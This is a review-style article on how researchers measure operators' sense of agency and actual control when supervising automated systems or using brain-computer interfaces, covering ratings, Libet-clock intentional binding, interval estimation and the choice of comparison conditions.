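# Measuring operators' sense of agency under automation and brain-computer interfaces

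## What the sense of agency is and why anyone would measure an operator's

Sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists usually study it with very simple acts, such as pressing a key and hearing a tone. Automation complicates the subject because an operator can play a very small part in a large outcome. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues asked thirteen people at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none with any particular skill in flying, to supervise a simulated aircraft. From time to time another aircraft appeared on the flight path. In one condition the machine detected the conflict, chose a new heading and entered it, and the participant only pressed a button to engage the command, which took effect only then. A message then showed whether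 the manoeuvre had worked. At the end of the block the experimenters asked how strongly the participant felt they had caused the manoeuvre, on a scale from 0 (no causal involvement) to 3 (strong causal involvement).

Either end of that scale is defensible. The participant caused the turn, since the aircraft would have stayed on course without the press, but had no part in noticing the problem or choosing the response. Pilots face the same puzzle in their work. In *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012) quote the engineer Sheldon Baron, who thought pilots' main worry about automation was the question "who is in control now, the human or the machine?"

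Safety is the most common reason for measuring an operator's sense of agency. People who supervise a machine are slow to notice its failures, lose track of its state and struggle to take over by hand, which human-factors researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* gives the Three Mile Island accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447 as examples, and describes a lost sense of agency as one proposed cause of the problem. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, add that operators may reject a system they do not feel in charge of, and that people monitor events under their own control more closely than other events. Blame is another reason, since organisations often hold the human supervisor responsible when an automated task fails.

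It is uncertain how much a reduced sense of agency contributes to the out-of-the-loop problem. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes a study in which the car's reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and look at the road, but the drivers still failed to stop it from hitting an object. A lost sense of agency would explain that result, but so would trust in the car.

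### Feeling and judgement

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, divide the sense of agency into two levels. The feeling of agency registers automatically, without concepts or reflection, whether one is the agent. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, describes this feeling as a "background buzz of control". The judgement of agency is an explicit belief about who did something. People form one when the situation calls for it, drawing on the feeling as well as background knowledge, context and social norms.

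The feeling of agency and the judgement of agency can disagree. Moore's example is a person alone in a room whose action has an unexpected result. The surprise weakens the feeling of agency, but the person will probably still conclude "that was me", because nobody else was there. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, found a similar split in people who gave a computer instructions. Participants judged that they had caused the final outcome when it was meaningful and the instruction was specific, but an indirect measure did not detect a feeling of agency.

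The simulator question, answered on a scale from 0 to 3, measures the judgement of agency. Researchers can't measure the feeling of agency by asking about it, because the answer would be a judgement, so they infer it from indirect signs. The most popular is intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the interval between a voluntary act and its effect.

Neither level establishes who actually did what. In *Sense of Agency*, Haggard (2026) separates the experience of agency from what he calls the facts of agency. He points out that people sometimes feel they did things they did not do, and sometimes do things without feeling responsible for the result. A court verdict is his example of a judgement of agency made by a third person, and it can contradict what the defendant reports.

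### Where the experience comes from

The comparator account adapts a model from research on how the brain controls movement. When the brain issues a motor command to reach a goal, it also sends a copy of the command, called the efference copy, to an internal model. This model predicts what the person should see and feel as a result, and the brain compares the prediction with the actual feedback. The person feels agency if the two match, and the feeling weakens or disappears if they do not.

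The standard illustration is that people cannot tickle themselves, supposedly because the brain predicts the touch and cancels it. Blakemore and her colleagues had people move a robotic interface with the left hand to produce a touch on the right palm after a delay of 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds. The touch became more ticklish as the delay grew, as if it increasingly came from somebody else.

Haggard objects that when everything goes as predicted, the comparator's output is zero, and it is not obvious how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of having done something. Another difficulty is that people can feel agency without any motor command. In an experiment by Wegner and colleagues that Synofzik and colleagues discuss, participants kept their arms still while a person behind them reached forward, so that the person's hands appeared where their own would have been.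 Participants who heard instructions announcing each movement in advance reported a good deal of control over those hands.

*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence against the comparator account. People aimed at a target with one quick pen stroke, with their arm covered and the cursor invisible. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, but on some trials where the stroke landed close to the target's edge, the computer showed the wrong colour. Under the comparator account, people should feel most responsible when the colour correctly reflects their stroke. Instead, they felt more responsible when the target turned green, which signalled that they had achieved their goal, whether or not they had hit it. In the first experiment, the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model fits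 the data than another, favoured the goal-based model by about 10 to the power of 116.

That overwhelmingly favours one of the two models as an account of these ratings. It is weaker evidence against the comparator as an account of the feeling of agency, because a responsibility slider collects judgements, which Synofzik and colleagues never thought the comparator could explain. The false colours also appeared only near the edge of the target, where people cannot predict very precisely whether they will hit or miss. Schreiner and colleagues widened that zone in a second experiment, and the pattern held.

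The cue-integration account grew out of such difficulties. It treats agency as something the brain estimates from several sources of evidence: motor predictions, feedback from the body, what the eyes see, prior thoughts about the act, knowledge of who else is around. Each source counts according to its reliability. In the Bayesian version, from *Sense of agency in health and disease*, the sense of agency is a posterior probability, meaning the degree of belief that remains once the evidence is in. For two cues, c1 and c2, and the hypothesis A that "I did it":

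p(A | c1, c2) = p(c1 | A) × p(c2 | A) × p(A) / p(c1, c2)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the brain starts at 50% on whether the person acted. It then receives a motor signal that is nine times as likely when the person acted as when they did not, and a picture on a screen that is twice as likely when they acted. Multiplying gives odds of 18 to 1, or about 95%. If the picture is a poor match, and only half as likely when they acted, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Without the motor signal, the same two pictures give 67% and 33%. The picture therefore changes the estimate by 13 points when there is a good motor signal and by 33 points when there is none.

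Some evidence supports this pattern. Moore describes an experiment in which a key press usually produced a tone. People's estimates of when they had pressed the key shifted towards the tone even on trials without one, so prediction alone was enough to cause the shift. When the tone followed less dependably, the shift appeared only on trials when the tone sounded, so the brain seemed to be relying on what happened after the press. The account's weakness is that unless experimenters measure each cue's reliability independently, they can choose weights after the fact that fit nearly any result.

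### When a machine does part of the work

A level of automation describes how many of a task's steps the machine performs. The simulator experiment had four levels, in line with Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 classification, and the machine detected the conflict at all of them. At the lowest level, the participant chose the heading, set it with a scroll wheel and engaged it. Over the next three levels, the machine took over the choice, then the setting as well, and finally the engagement, which left the participant to watch. Car makers use a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1 the car assists with either steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver does the rest. At level 3 the car does all the driving but may prompt the driver to take over. At level 4 it can manage even if the driver does not respond, and at level 5 it can drive wherever a human could.

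The comparator account gives little reason to expect agency to decline gradually in the simulator. At three of the four levels, the participant pressed the same button and waited for the same message, so the motor command and its predicted result barely changed. Agency should drop at the top level, where the participant no longer pressed the button. On the cue-integration account, agency should drop at each step, because choosing a heading and setting it are evidence of authorship. The participants' ratings did fall at every step, and Berberian and colleagues took this as support for cue integration. But participants also knew what they had and had not done in each block, which would be enough to produce graded ratings.

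In shared control, the user's command and the machine's command blend into one output. Berberian and colleagues describe a video game in which players steered a semi-automatic robot around obstacles, with 30%, 50% or 70% of the authority over its movement. On the comparator account, each correction by the machine is a mismatch and should somewhat reduce the sense of agency. If goals matter more, a correction that brings the robot to its target should not reduce it and may increase it. Players' feeling of control depended on both their share of authority and how well the task went, which suggests that both accounts are partly right. It made no difference whether the robot took 400 or 1,000 milliseconds to register a command. This result is hard to reconcile with a comparator that is sensitive to timing, although 400 milliseconds may already be too late to count as a match.

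A brain-computer interface decodes brain activity into commands, so that a person can move a cursor by imagining a hand movement. Many such devices use EEG, the weak electrical signals that electrodes pick up on the scalp, and Wen and colleagues note that decoding these signals is far less accurate than ordinary voluntary control. Because the device bypasses the muscles, users also lack the usual feedback from a moving limb. Haggard allows that the brain's internal model may represent a machine as well as a limb, so a user who attempts a movement might still generate a prediction to compare with the cursor's motion. Every decoding error would then register as a mismatch. If a device required no attempted movement, the comparator would have no prediction to use. According to cue integration, users with weak or missing motor evidence should rely heavily on what they see. They should then feel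 agency over any cursor that does what they intended, whoever is moving it, which is a more troubling problem for a test of control.

*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) reports that people rated their agency over a sound similarly whether they believed a movement or a particular thought had triggered it. Belief seems to have been enough to produce a sense of agency, at least as measured by explicit ratings.

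### Actual control

Everything so far concerns what operators experience. Actual control is how far the outcome really depends on what the operator does, whatever the operator feels. The simplest formula for it comes from research on learning, where it goes by the name of contingency:

contingency = P(outcome given the act) − P(outcome without the act)

A contingency of 1 means the outcome happens when the person acts and never otherwise, and a contingency of 0 means acting makes no difference. Shanks and Dickinson (1991), in *Instrumental judgment and performance under variations in action-outcome contingency and contiguity*, asked people to work out whether pressing a space bar made a triangle on a screen light up. In three of the problems, a press within any given second lit the triangle with probability 0.875, while the probability that it lit up without a press was 0.125, 0.5 or 0.875,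 giving contingencies of 0.75, 0.375 and 0. People rated how far the press caused the flash on a scale from 0 to 100. Their ratings fell as contingency fell, although the drop between contingencies of 0.375 and 0 was too small to be statistically reliable.

So people can track actual control, at least roughly. But Shanks and Dickinson had told their participants that it was best to press some of the time and hold off some of the time. Operators can seldom do this at work, and a hypothetical example shows why that matters. Two operators supervise two conflict-avoidance systems. Each has met 200 conflicts, pressing "engage" in 100 and doing nothing in the other 100.

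| | Successes after a press | Successes without a press | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console 1 | 95 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 |
| Console 2 | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 |

At console 2, the machine usually goes ahead on its own if nobody presses. An operator who always pressed would see a 95% success rate at either console and would never collect the evidence needed to tell them apart.

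The formula equals the causal effect of the act only if the operator does not save the button for unusually hard or easy cases. Its value also depends on which act one has in mind. In the simulator condition with the single "engage" button, whether the turn happened depended entirely on the press, but the participant had no influence on its direction.

Contingency can describe continuous control too. Penton, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the sense of agency and its relation to subclinical traits*, had people steer a cursor with a trackpad. The cursor froze during some periods when they were moving and jittered during an equal number when they were holding still. If it freezes in one of ten moving periods and jitters in one of ten still periods, the contingency between hand and cursor is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and with four of each it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An experimenter can therefore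 set in advance how much control people have and separately ask how much they feel they have.

People's sense of agency need not rise and fall with their actual control. Pagliari and colleagues review several experiments in which computer assistance ignored some of people's commands, reducing their actual control, but improved their performance and raised their sense of agency. This is a serious problem for using the sense of agency as a safeguard. Debates about autonomous weapons have produced the idea of meaningful human control, which requires humans to control a system in a way that can justify holding them responsible for what it does. Whether an operator meets that requirement depends heavily on actual control, which ratings and time judgements don't measure. Could they still show whether an operator is at console 1 or console 2?

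## How to run the measurements: ratings, clock reports and interval estimates

To tell console 1 from console 2, a measurement would have to change when the operator's real influence changes. This is easy to check in laboratory tasks because the experimenter sets the influence. In the standard task, a key press always produces a tone. In the comparison condition, the computer plays the tone whatever the participant does. Participants therefore have full control over the tone in one condition and none in the other, and the experimenter only has to measure what they experience in each.

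### Ratings

The wording of the question determines what a rating means. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?*, had 78 people press a key to sound a tone. After each block, participants answered the question "How confident do you feel that your key presses produced the tones?" on a nine-point scale from "not at all" to "very much".

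That question is about causation. Other experimenters ask how much control people felt, and the answers can differ. An operator at console 2 could fairly claim to have caused a manoeuvre but not to have controlled it. A question for operators should therefore name the event it concerns, such as the start of the manoeuvre or the choice of heading, and ask about causing and controlling it separately.

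An average rating near the middle of the scale can hide strong disagreement, so experimenters should also publish the spread. In *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency*, 25 people rated whether they had caused a sound and whether they had felt in control of it, on a scale with its neutral point at 50. The mean of the two ratings was 57, statistically indistinguishable from neutral, but 14 participants averaged 77 and the other 11 averaged 33. This does not prove that there are two kinds of people, because splitting participants at the neutral point guarantees a group on each side.

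The simplest rating scale is yes or no. Wen and colleagues note that ratings on scales with many levels may change more linearly as the task changes. Dong, Sandberg and colleagues (2015), in *The development of a sense of control scale*, let participants build their own scales. Participants moved a mouse cursor to a remembered target while the computer contributed between none and all of the cursor's movement. Their scales had between 3 and 20 steps, most often six. Six was still the most common choice when a new group experienced 36 levels of interference instead of six. The resulting scale runs from 1 to 6: no control, almost no control, little control, some control, almost full control, full control.

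The experiment also compared ratings with performance. Ratings had fallen halfway when the computer supplied 51% to 60% of the movement, depending on the group, while accuracy had fallen halfway only at 79% to 87%. In this task, people thus reported losing control well before they began to miss badly. But the cursor visibly jittered and drifted, and a machine that took over smoothly would give its operator fewer clues.

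Dong and colleagues collected a rating after each of 288 trials, while Dewey and Knoblich collected one per block. Rating every trial lets the experimenter relate each answer to that trial's delay or success, but it interrupts the task and keeps reminding people what the study is about. Rating once per block avoids the interruptions, but it relies on memory and yields very few numbers. Ratings may also interfere with time judgements. Dong and colleagues describe an experiment by Ebert and Wegner in which ratings and interval estimates correlated only when participants gave both in the same block. An experimenter who wants the two measures to be independent should collect them in separate blocks.

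Hindsight can distort any rating. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a review of research on ageing and agency, warns that people may see an outcome and then reason that they must have produced it, or may guess what the researcher hopes to find. Wen and colleagues add that people who notice several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even if their sense of agency is the same in all of them. For example, when experimenters delay the feedback from an action, ratings fall steadily as the delay grows, although participants still understand that they caused the feedback.

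It helps to word the question the same way and ask it at the same point each time. It also helps to include a decoy condition, which looks different but leaves the person's control unchanged. Any change in ratings there indicates how much of the difference between the other conditions might come from this habit.

The Sense of Agency Scale (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017) is a questionnaire about people's sense of agency in life in general. Respondents rate 13 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six express agency ("I am in full control of what I do") and seven express its absence ("The outcomes of my actions generally surprise me"). The two subscales correlate at only −0.39, so a single total would combine two different measures. When Tapal and colleagues retested 91 people after two months, the subscales correlated with their earlier values at 0.78 and 0.74.

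That stability makes the questionnaire useful for describing who took part, but poor for comparing one console with another. The ten-item Sense of Agency Rating Scale, which researchers first developed for hypnosis, measures agency in a single experience. With the general version in *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues*, people think back to the task they have just finished and rate statements such as "I chose how to respond" on a seven-point scale.

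### The clock method

Experimenters can measure intentional binding without mentioning agency, since participants report only when things happened. Participants usually time events using a clock face with a fast-moving hand, now generally known as the Libet clock. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026) recount in *Decoding time from space* that Wilhelm Wundt introduced it to study how people combine sights and sounds, and that Benjamin Libet used it in the 1980s to time conscious intentions. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, used it in the experiment that gave intentional binding its name, and most later experimenters have followed their procedure.

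The hand takes 2,560 milliseconds to go round a clock face marked in fives from 0 to 55, so each of the sixty minute positions lasts about 43 milliseconds. The experiment has four kinds of block. The press or the tone occurs alone in the baseline blocks, while the press causes the tone in the operant blocks.

| Block | What happens | What the participant reports |
|---|---|---|
| Action baseline | A key press, with no tone | When they pressed |
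| Tone baseline | A tone, with no key press | When they heard the tone |
| Operant, action | A key press, then a tone 250 ms later | When they pressed |
| Operant, tone | A key press, then a tone 250 ms later | When they heard the tone |

Each trial starts with the clock hand at a random position. The participant lets it go round once and then presses whenever they like, without choosing a clock position in advance. In the tone baseline, the computer plays the tone at a random moment within a range that roughly matches when people press, which was 2.5 to 8 seconds into the trial in the 2002 experiment. The hand keeps moving for 1,500 to 2,500 milliseconds after the event, because stopping there would reveal the answer. The participant then types the hand's position at the event or clicks on it.

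The instructions should define the event to be reported, for example as the start or the end of the key press. Most experimenters don't specify which they mean. Han and colleagues cite work by Pockett and Miller in which people gave earlier times when told to report the start than when told to report the end. Participants should also know before the trial which event they will have to report. Han and colleagues also describe an experiment by Haggard and Cole in which people who learned this only after pressing reported almost the same time for the press and the tone.

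Haggard and colleagues ran 40 trials per block. Render, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2024), in *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding*, ran 25 after three practice trials and varied the order of the blocks between participants. The whole set took about 25 minutes. If a participant forgot to press, an error message stayed on the screen for three seconds, so inattention made the session longer.

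Shorter versions can work. Cubillas, Landáburu and Matute (2020), in *Methodological Factors Involved in the Study of Temporal Binding*, used only ten trials per condition with Labclock Web, a free program that runs the clock in a browser. They compared a tone that came 1 millisecond after the press with one that came 100 milliseconds after it. The 37 participants they analysed reported pressing about 25 milliseconds later when the tone was delayed. They excluded anyone who pressed on fewer than 75% of the trials in either condition. This design measures only the shift in the press, so an experimenter who also wants the shift in the tone needs blocks in which people report when they heard it.

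To score a trial, subtract the actual time from the reported time. If the hand stood at 20 when the person pressed and they report 21.5, the error is 1.5 × 43, or about 64 milliseconds late. Errors that cross the top of the clock need correcting: a press at 58 with a report of 1 is three positions late, and not 57 early. Then average the errors in each block. Render and colleagues took medians, since with 25 trials a few wild answers can distort a mean. The binding scores are:

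action binding = error for the action in the operant block − error for the action in the baseline block

outcome binding = error for the tone in the baseline block − error for the tone in the operant block

total binding = action binding + outcome binding

With these signs, a positive score always means the two events moved towards each other. Haggard and colleagues subtracted the baseline from the operant block for both events, so a tone shift of −46 ms in their paper is an outcome binding of +46 ms here. Anyone comparing studies should check which convention each one uses.

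### The 2002 experiment in figures

Haggard and colleagues tested nine people, and added two conditions in which the participant did not act. In one, a magnetic pulse over the brain's motor area made the right hand twitch. In the other, a pulse over a different area produced an audible click but no movement. A tone followed the twitch or click by 250 milliseconds, as it followed the key press. The errors, in milliseconds, were:

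| Event before the tone | Event judged | Baseline error | Operant error | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | Press | 6 | 21 | 15 |
| | Tone | 15 | −31 | 46 |
| Twitch from the pulse | Twitch | 83 | 56 | −27 |
| | Tone | 15 | 46 | −31 |
| Click only | Click | 32 | 25 | −7 |
| | Tone | 15 | 7 | 8 |

Total binding was 61 milliseconds for the key press (15 + 46), −58 for the twitch (−27 − 31), and 1 for the click (−7 + 8). Relative to the baselines, people experienced their own press and its tone as closer together, and the twitch and its tone as further apart.

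These totals are changes in the length of the perceived interval. Going by the baselines, the press and the tone should have seemed 250 + 15 − 6 = 259 milliseconds apart. In the operant blocks they seemed 250 − 31 − 21 = 198 milliseconds apart, which is 61 milliseconds less. For the twitch, the interval was 182 milliseconds going by the baselines and 240 in the operant blocks, which is 58 milliseconds more. This reversal depends heavily on the baseline, in which people placed the twitch 83 milliseconds late. Without baselines, all three operant intervals (198, 240 and 232 milliseconds) would look shorter than the true 250. Researchers still dispute what a fair baseline is, and whether binding reflects agency or only causation.

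The statistical evidence was moderate, with a p-value of 0.022 for the test of whether the shifts depended on both the kind of action and the event judged. Recordings from the hand muscle ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that people pressed more slowly when a tone was due.

One person's clock reports are also noisy. The reported time of the press varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 60 milliseconds. With 40 trials in each block, the uncertainty in one person's action binding is about 14 milliseconds, nearly as large as the average effect of 15 milliseconds. A group can therefore show a reliable shift even when each operator's score is too imprecise to mean much.

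A second experiment, with twelve new people, varied the delay and measured only the tone. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, outcome binding was 97 milliseconds at a delay of 250 milliseconds, 35 at 450 and 11 at 650. When the three delays came in random order, it was 32, −4 and −16. A short, predictable delay is therefore the safest choice for the clock method. The same fixed delay of 250 milliseconds gave an outcome binding of 46 in one group and 97 in the other, so a score from one laboratory can't serve as a norm for judging an operator in another.

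In *Examining the effect of Libet clock stimulus parameters on temporal binding*, a faster clock hand produced more binding, while the markings on the clock face and the length of the hand made no significant difference. Experimenters should therefore keep the hand's speed constant across conditions and report it.

Eye movements are harder to hold constant. Han and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which people made fewer eye movements towards the clock hand just before a tone they had triggered than before a baseline tone. They were then more likely to place the tone near where the hand had been at the press. Some outcome binding may therefore come from where people look, so it is sensible to use an eye tracker, or at least a fixation point in the middle of the clock.

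Repeating the task is another way to estimate the noise. Render and colleagues had 20 people do the task twice, with a neutral film in between. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gets the same value both times, was 0.88 and 0.85 for the two baseline blocks and 0.79 for the operant tone block. It was only 0.57 for the operant action block, which action binding depends on.

### Interval estimation and reproduction

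In interval estimation, the participant presses a key, hears a tone, and estimates how many milliseconds passed between them without using a clock. In the reproduction version, they hold down a key for as long as the interval seemed to last. The comparison condition usually has two events that the participant only observes, such as a pair of tones separated by the same interval.

Damsma, Schlichting and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating time*, compared reproduction with spoken or written estimates and with marking a length on a line. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, take these results to mean that reproduction is about as accurate and precise as the alternatives for short intervals. Reproduction spares people from thinking in milliseconds, but it adds the time needed to press and release the key. This added time cancels out when comparing two conditions only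 if it is the same in both.

The delay has to vary, because people who always hear the same gap soon settle on a single answer. Dewey and Knoblich used 200, 400 and 1,200 milliseconds, and Gutzeit and colleagues used 300, 500 and 700. Both conditions should contain the same delays equally often. People's estimates shift towards the average of the durations they have recently experienced (central tendency), so longer delays in one block would inflate the estimates in that block.

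Practice matters more for interval estimates than for clock reports, since few people know what 400 milliseconds feels like. In a practice block, the participant estimates a series of intervals and sees the correct figure after each. Both conditions should include the same amount of practice, and the feedback should stop before the real trials begin, because continued feedback would teach people to correct the distortion that the experiment is meant to detect.

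Dewey and Knoblich gave each participant 30 trials for every combination of condition and delay, 180 in all. They arranged these in four blocks in the order ABBA, so that fatigue and practice affected both conditions about equally. Gutzeit and colleagues planned for an effect half as large as the standard deviation of the differences between conditions. They needed about 33 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it, and recruited 40 so that they could assign equal numbers to each order. Earlier reproduction experiments had found larger effects, of 0.68 to 0.82 standard deviations, but planning for the smaller effect is safer.

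Before calculating binding, the experimenter should check that each person's estimates rise with the real delays. Someone who answers "400" every time, or whose answers are unrelated to the delay, has not done the task. A simple rule is to correlate estimates with real delays across all of each person's trials and drop anyone below a threshold. The experimenter should set the threshold before collecting data and apply the check without regard to condition, so that it cannot favour people who show the expected effect.

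This example works through the rest of the calculation for an invented participant, who has only eight usable trials to keep it short. Because some trials were lost, the two conditions have different delays.

| Condition | Real delays (ms) | Estimates (ms) | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key press, then tone | 300, 500, 700, 700 | 260, 380, 500, 540 | 420 |
| Two tones | 300, 300, 500, 700 | 300, 320, 450, 610 | 420 |

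The estimates correlate with the delays at 0.95, so the participant stays in. The raw score is the average for two tones minus the average for the key press, and comes to 420 − 420 = 0, which looks like no binding. But the key-press trials had longer real delays, 550 milliseconds on average against 450. A regression can remove the effect of this difference:

estimate = a + b × real delay + c × agency

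Here "agency" is 1 for trials with a key press and 0 for trials with two tones. The best-fitting line has a = 105, b = 0.7 and c = −70. Each extra 100 milliseconds of real delay adds 70 milliseconds to the estimate. Pressing the key subtracts 70 milliseconds, which is the binding score.

Comparing the two conditions at each delay also gives an average difference of 70 milliseconds. At a delay of 300 milliseconds, the average estimate was 310 for two tones and 260 for the key press, a difference of 50. At 500 the estimates were 450 and 380, a difference of 70, and at 700 they were 610 and 520, a difference of 90.

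Some analysts take a shortcut by fitting a line to all the trials without the agency term and comparing the residuals in the two conditions. Here this gives 64, because it wrongly counts some of the binding as an effect of delay. The shortcut is harmless when both conditions have the same delays. Once every participant has a score, the experimenter tests whether the average differs from zero.

In the invented data, the difference grows with the delay. Dewey and Knoblich found the same pattern when participants reproduced intervals, which they made shorter after their own key press than between two tones. Dewey and Knoblich also cite studies that found binding at intervals of up to four seconds when people judged the interval directly. Experimenters using estimation can therefore test delays at which the 2002 clock experiment found almost no binding. This is useful in simulations of real equipment,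 which seldom responds within a quarter of a second.

### Choosing between the clock and estimation

Clock reports can show whether people judged the action later, the outcome earlier, or both. An interval estimate gives one number, so a score of 70 milliseconds could come from either shift. The distinction matters because action binding and outcome binding may have different causes, and Render and colleagues cite studies in which the two did not correlate across people.

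Clock reports require participants to watch the clock. An air traffic controller can't follow a spinning clock hand and a radar screen at once, so adding the clock would change the task. Didion and colleagues chose interval estimation for their experiments on instructing a computer for this reason, and because it takes much less time when there are several conditions. Muth and colleagues, whose work Han and colleagues review, kept the eyes free by replacing the clock with a stream of spoken letters. Participants reported which letter they were hearing when they acted and when the result appeared, and most of the experiments still found binding.

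Clock reports and interval estimates are not interchangeable. Siebertz and Jansen (2022), in *Diverging implicit measurement of sense of agency*, gave both to the same people. According to Han and colleagues, the evidence moderately favoured no correlation between the two scores, and the clock was more reliable. One explanation is that estimation adds more measurement error, which would hide a real correlation. Another is that judging when something happened and judging how long it lasted are different abilities. In either case, if one study finds less binding with interval estimates in an automated cockpit than another found with the clock in a manual one, the difference cannot be attributed to automation.

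Both methods also interrupt the operator, and neither gives a usable result from a single trial. Wen and colleagues consider binding too noisy to interpret from one trial, so it can't be used to monitor in real time whether an operator is still in control.

### Loudness and brain signals

Sensory attenuation, another implicit measure, is people's tendency to experience the effects of their own actions as weaker than identical effects they did not cause. Dewey and Knoblich measured it with tones. Participants first pressed a key 50 times, and each press sounded the same tone 50 milliseconds later. In the test, either the participant's press or the computer produced that tone. Another tone came about a second later, and the participant said which was louder. The program adjusted the later tone's loudness until participants picked each tone about half the time. The self-made tone is attenuated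 if the later tone that matches it is quieter than the one that matches the computer-made tone.

The effect was not statistically reliable across all 78 participants and appeared only in those who had done the interval task beforehand. Wen and colleagues add that attenuation weakens as the delay grows but stops changing beyond about 200 milliseconds, so it can't distinguish between the slower responses of most machines.

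Researchers could use brain signals to measure agency without asking operators questions. EEG recordings contain a negative wave about 100 milliseconds after an outcome, known as N1, and a positive one at about 300 milliseconds, known as P3. Wen and colleagues cite several studies in which these waves were smaller when people felt agency. During continuous movement such as steering, the responses to successive events overlap, so researchers look instead at a rhythm of about 8 to 12 cycles per second, which weakens when people feel in control.

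The rhythm also weakens when people prepare a movement or pay attention, so a drop in the rhythm alone can't establish that someone feels agency. Many brain-computer interfaces use the same rhythm to work out what the user wants to do, which makes it even harder to interpret in their users.

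## Choosing a comparison condition, and whether binding measures agency at all

A binding score is a difference between two conditions, so it depends as much on the comparison condition as on the action. Suppose people judge the gap between their key press and a tone to be 70 milliseconds shorter than an equal gap between two tones. Agency might explain the difference, but people who press a key also move, know when the first event is coming and attend to different things, and each of these can change how long an interval seems. Experimenters who have tried to remove these differences disagree about how much binding remains.

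### What else the usual comparisons change

People who listen to two tones do not move, and Gutzeit and colleagues cite experiments in which moving a hand, or only preparing to move it, changed people's sense of time. Listening probably also takes less attention than acting. In a standard model of time estimation, an internal pacemaker emits pulses and the brain counts them, so a person who is busy with something else misses some pulses and judges the interval shorter. An action could therefore make an interval seem shorter just because it takes more attention.

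The clock method has a similar problem. Its baseline blocks contain one event, a press or a tone, while its operant blocks contain both. The number of events in an interval affects how long it seems, although researchers disagree on whether more events make it seem longer or shorter.

In a passive movement, a machine or another person presses the participant's finger down. This keeps the movement and the feel of the key but removes the decision to press and, usually, the participant's knowledge of when the press will come. Gutzeit and colleagues describe a clock experiment by Kirsch and colleagues in which the difference in binding disappeared when voluntary and involuntary presses were equally predictable. Passive movements can also make the difference look too small. Antusch, Custers and colleagues (2021), in *Studying the sense of agency in the absence of motor movement*, warn that people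 who feel a lever start to move may imagine pressing, or begin to press, which would leave some agency in a condition that should have none.

In the 2002 clock experiment, a magnetic pulse produced the stimulated movement, a twitch. The twitch and the tone seemed further apart than in the baselines. This is weaker evidence that binding needs a voluntary act than it seems, because the twitch is abrupt as well as involuntary, and Antusch and colleagues note that magnetic pulses are among the only methods to produce such a strong reversal. When a mechanical lever moves the finger, people still show binding, though less of it.

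Antusch and colleagues found reversed binding without any movement. Their 22 participants rested their index fingers on two small vibrating plates. A vibration under one finger led to a high tone 250 milliseconds later, and a vibration under the other led to a low one. Participants timed the vibration or the tone on the clock. Compared with the baselines, the two events seemed 73 milliseconds further apart. A negative binding score therefore does not by itself mean that someone has lost agency over an action.

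### Intention or causation

Buehner and Humphreys (2009) argued in *Causal binding of actions to their effects* that the time between two events seems shorter when people experience one as the cause of the other. In their task, participants anticipated when a stimulus would arrive. Their responses implied a shorter wait when they had caused the stimulus than when it arrived just as predictably after an equal interval but they had not caused it. On this view, a voluntary act produces binding because it is an unusually clear cause.

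If that is right, involuntary causes should produce binding too. *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment in which Buehner repeated the 2002 study but replaced the magnetic pulse with a machine that pressed the key with the participant's finger. The involuntary press produced some binding, but less than a voluntary one. Intention might explain the difference, but so might predictability, since Buehner did not match how well people could predict the two kinds of press.

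Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional binding without intentional action*, tried to reproduce everything about a button press except the action itself. Participants saw a virtual hand through a virtual-reality headset. In one condition, they pressed a virtual button and the virtual hand moved with their own. In another, they kept still and watched a recording of the hand pressing the button, while a stimulator on their finger simulated the touch. In a third, the button went down by itself. Each time, a tone followed, and participants estimated the delay between the button going down and the tone.

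The estimates were equally short for the participant's own press and the replayed one, and longer when the button moved by itself. But in a follow-up experiment, which a member of the team describes in the NeuroBanter blog post *Intentional binding without intentional action*, people reported more agency when they pressed than when they watched. Felt agency therefore differed between two conditions in which binding did not, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses binding to measure agency.

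### Central tendency and the failed replication

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding – Is it just causal binding?*, suspected that central tendency, the pull of estimates towards the average delay, had hidden a real difference. Suzuki and colleagues had randomly mixed delays of 200, 400 and 800 milliseconds, which average 467. Suppose a participant pulls every estimate halfway towards that average, so that the three delays are estimated as 333, 433 and 633 milliseconds. If pressing the button also makes every interval feel 60 milliseconds shorter, and the participant keeps the same average in mind throughout the session, the pull halves this effect too, and only 30 milliseconds of binding appear in the data.

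Central tendency can also create a difference unrelated to agency. If people are less sure of the intervals in one condition, they may rely more on the average interval when estimating them. Their estimates will then be shorter than in the other condition at 800 milliseconds, which looks like binding, and longer at 200 milliseconds. Suzuki and colleagues found that the shortening was greatest at 800 milliseconds and almost absent at 200.

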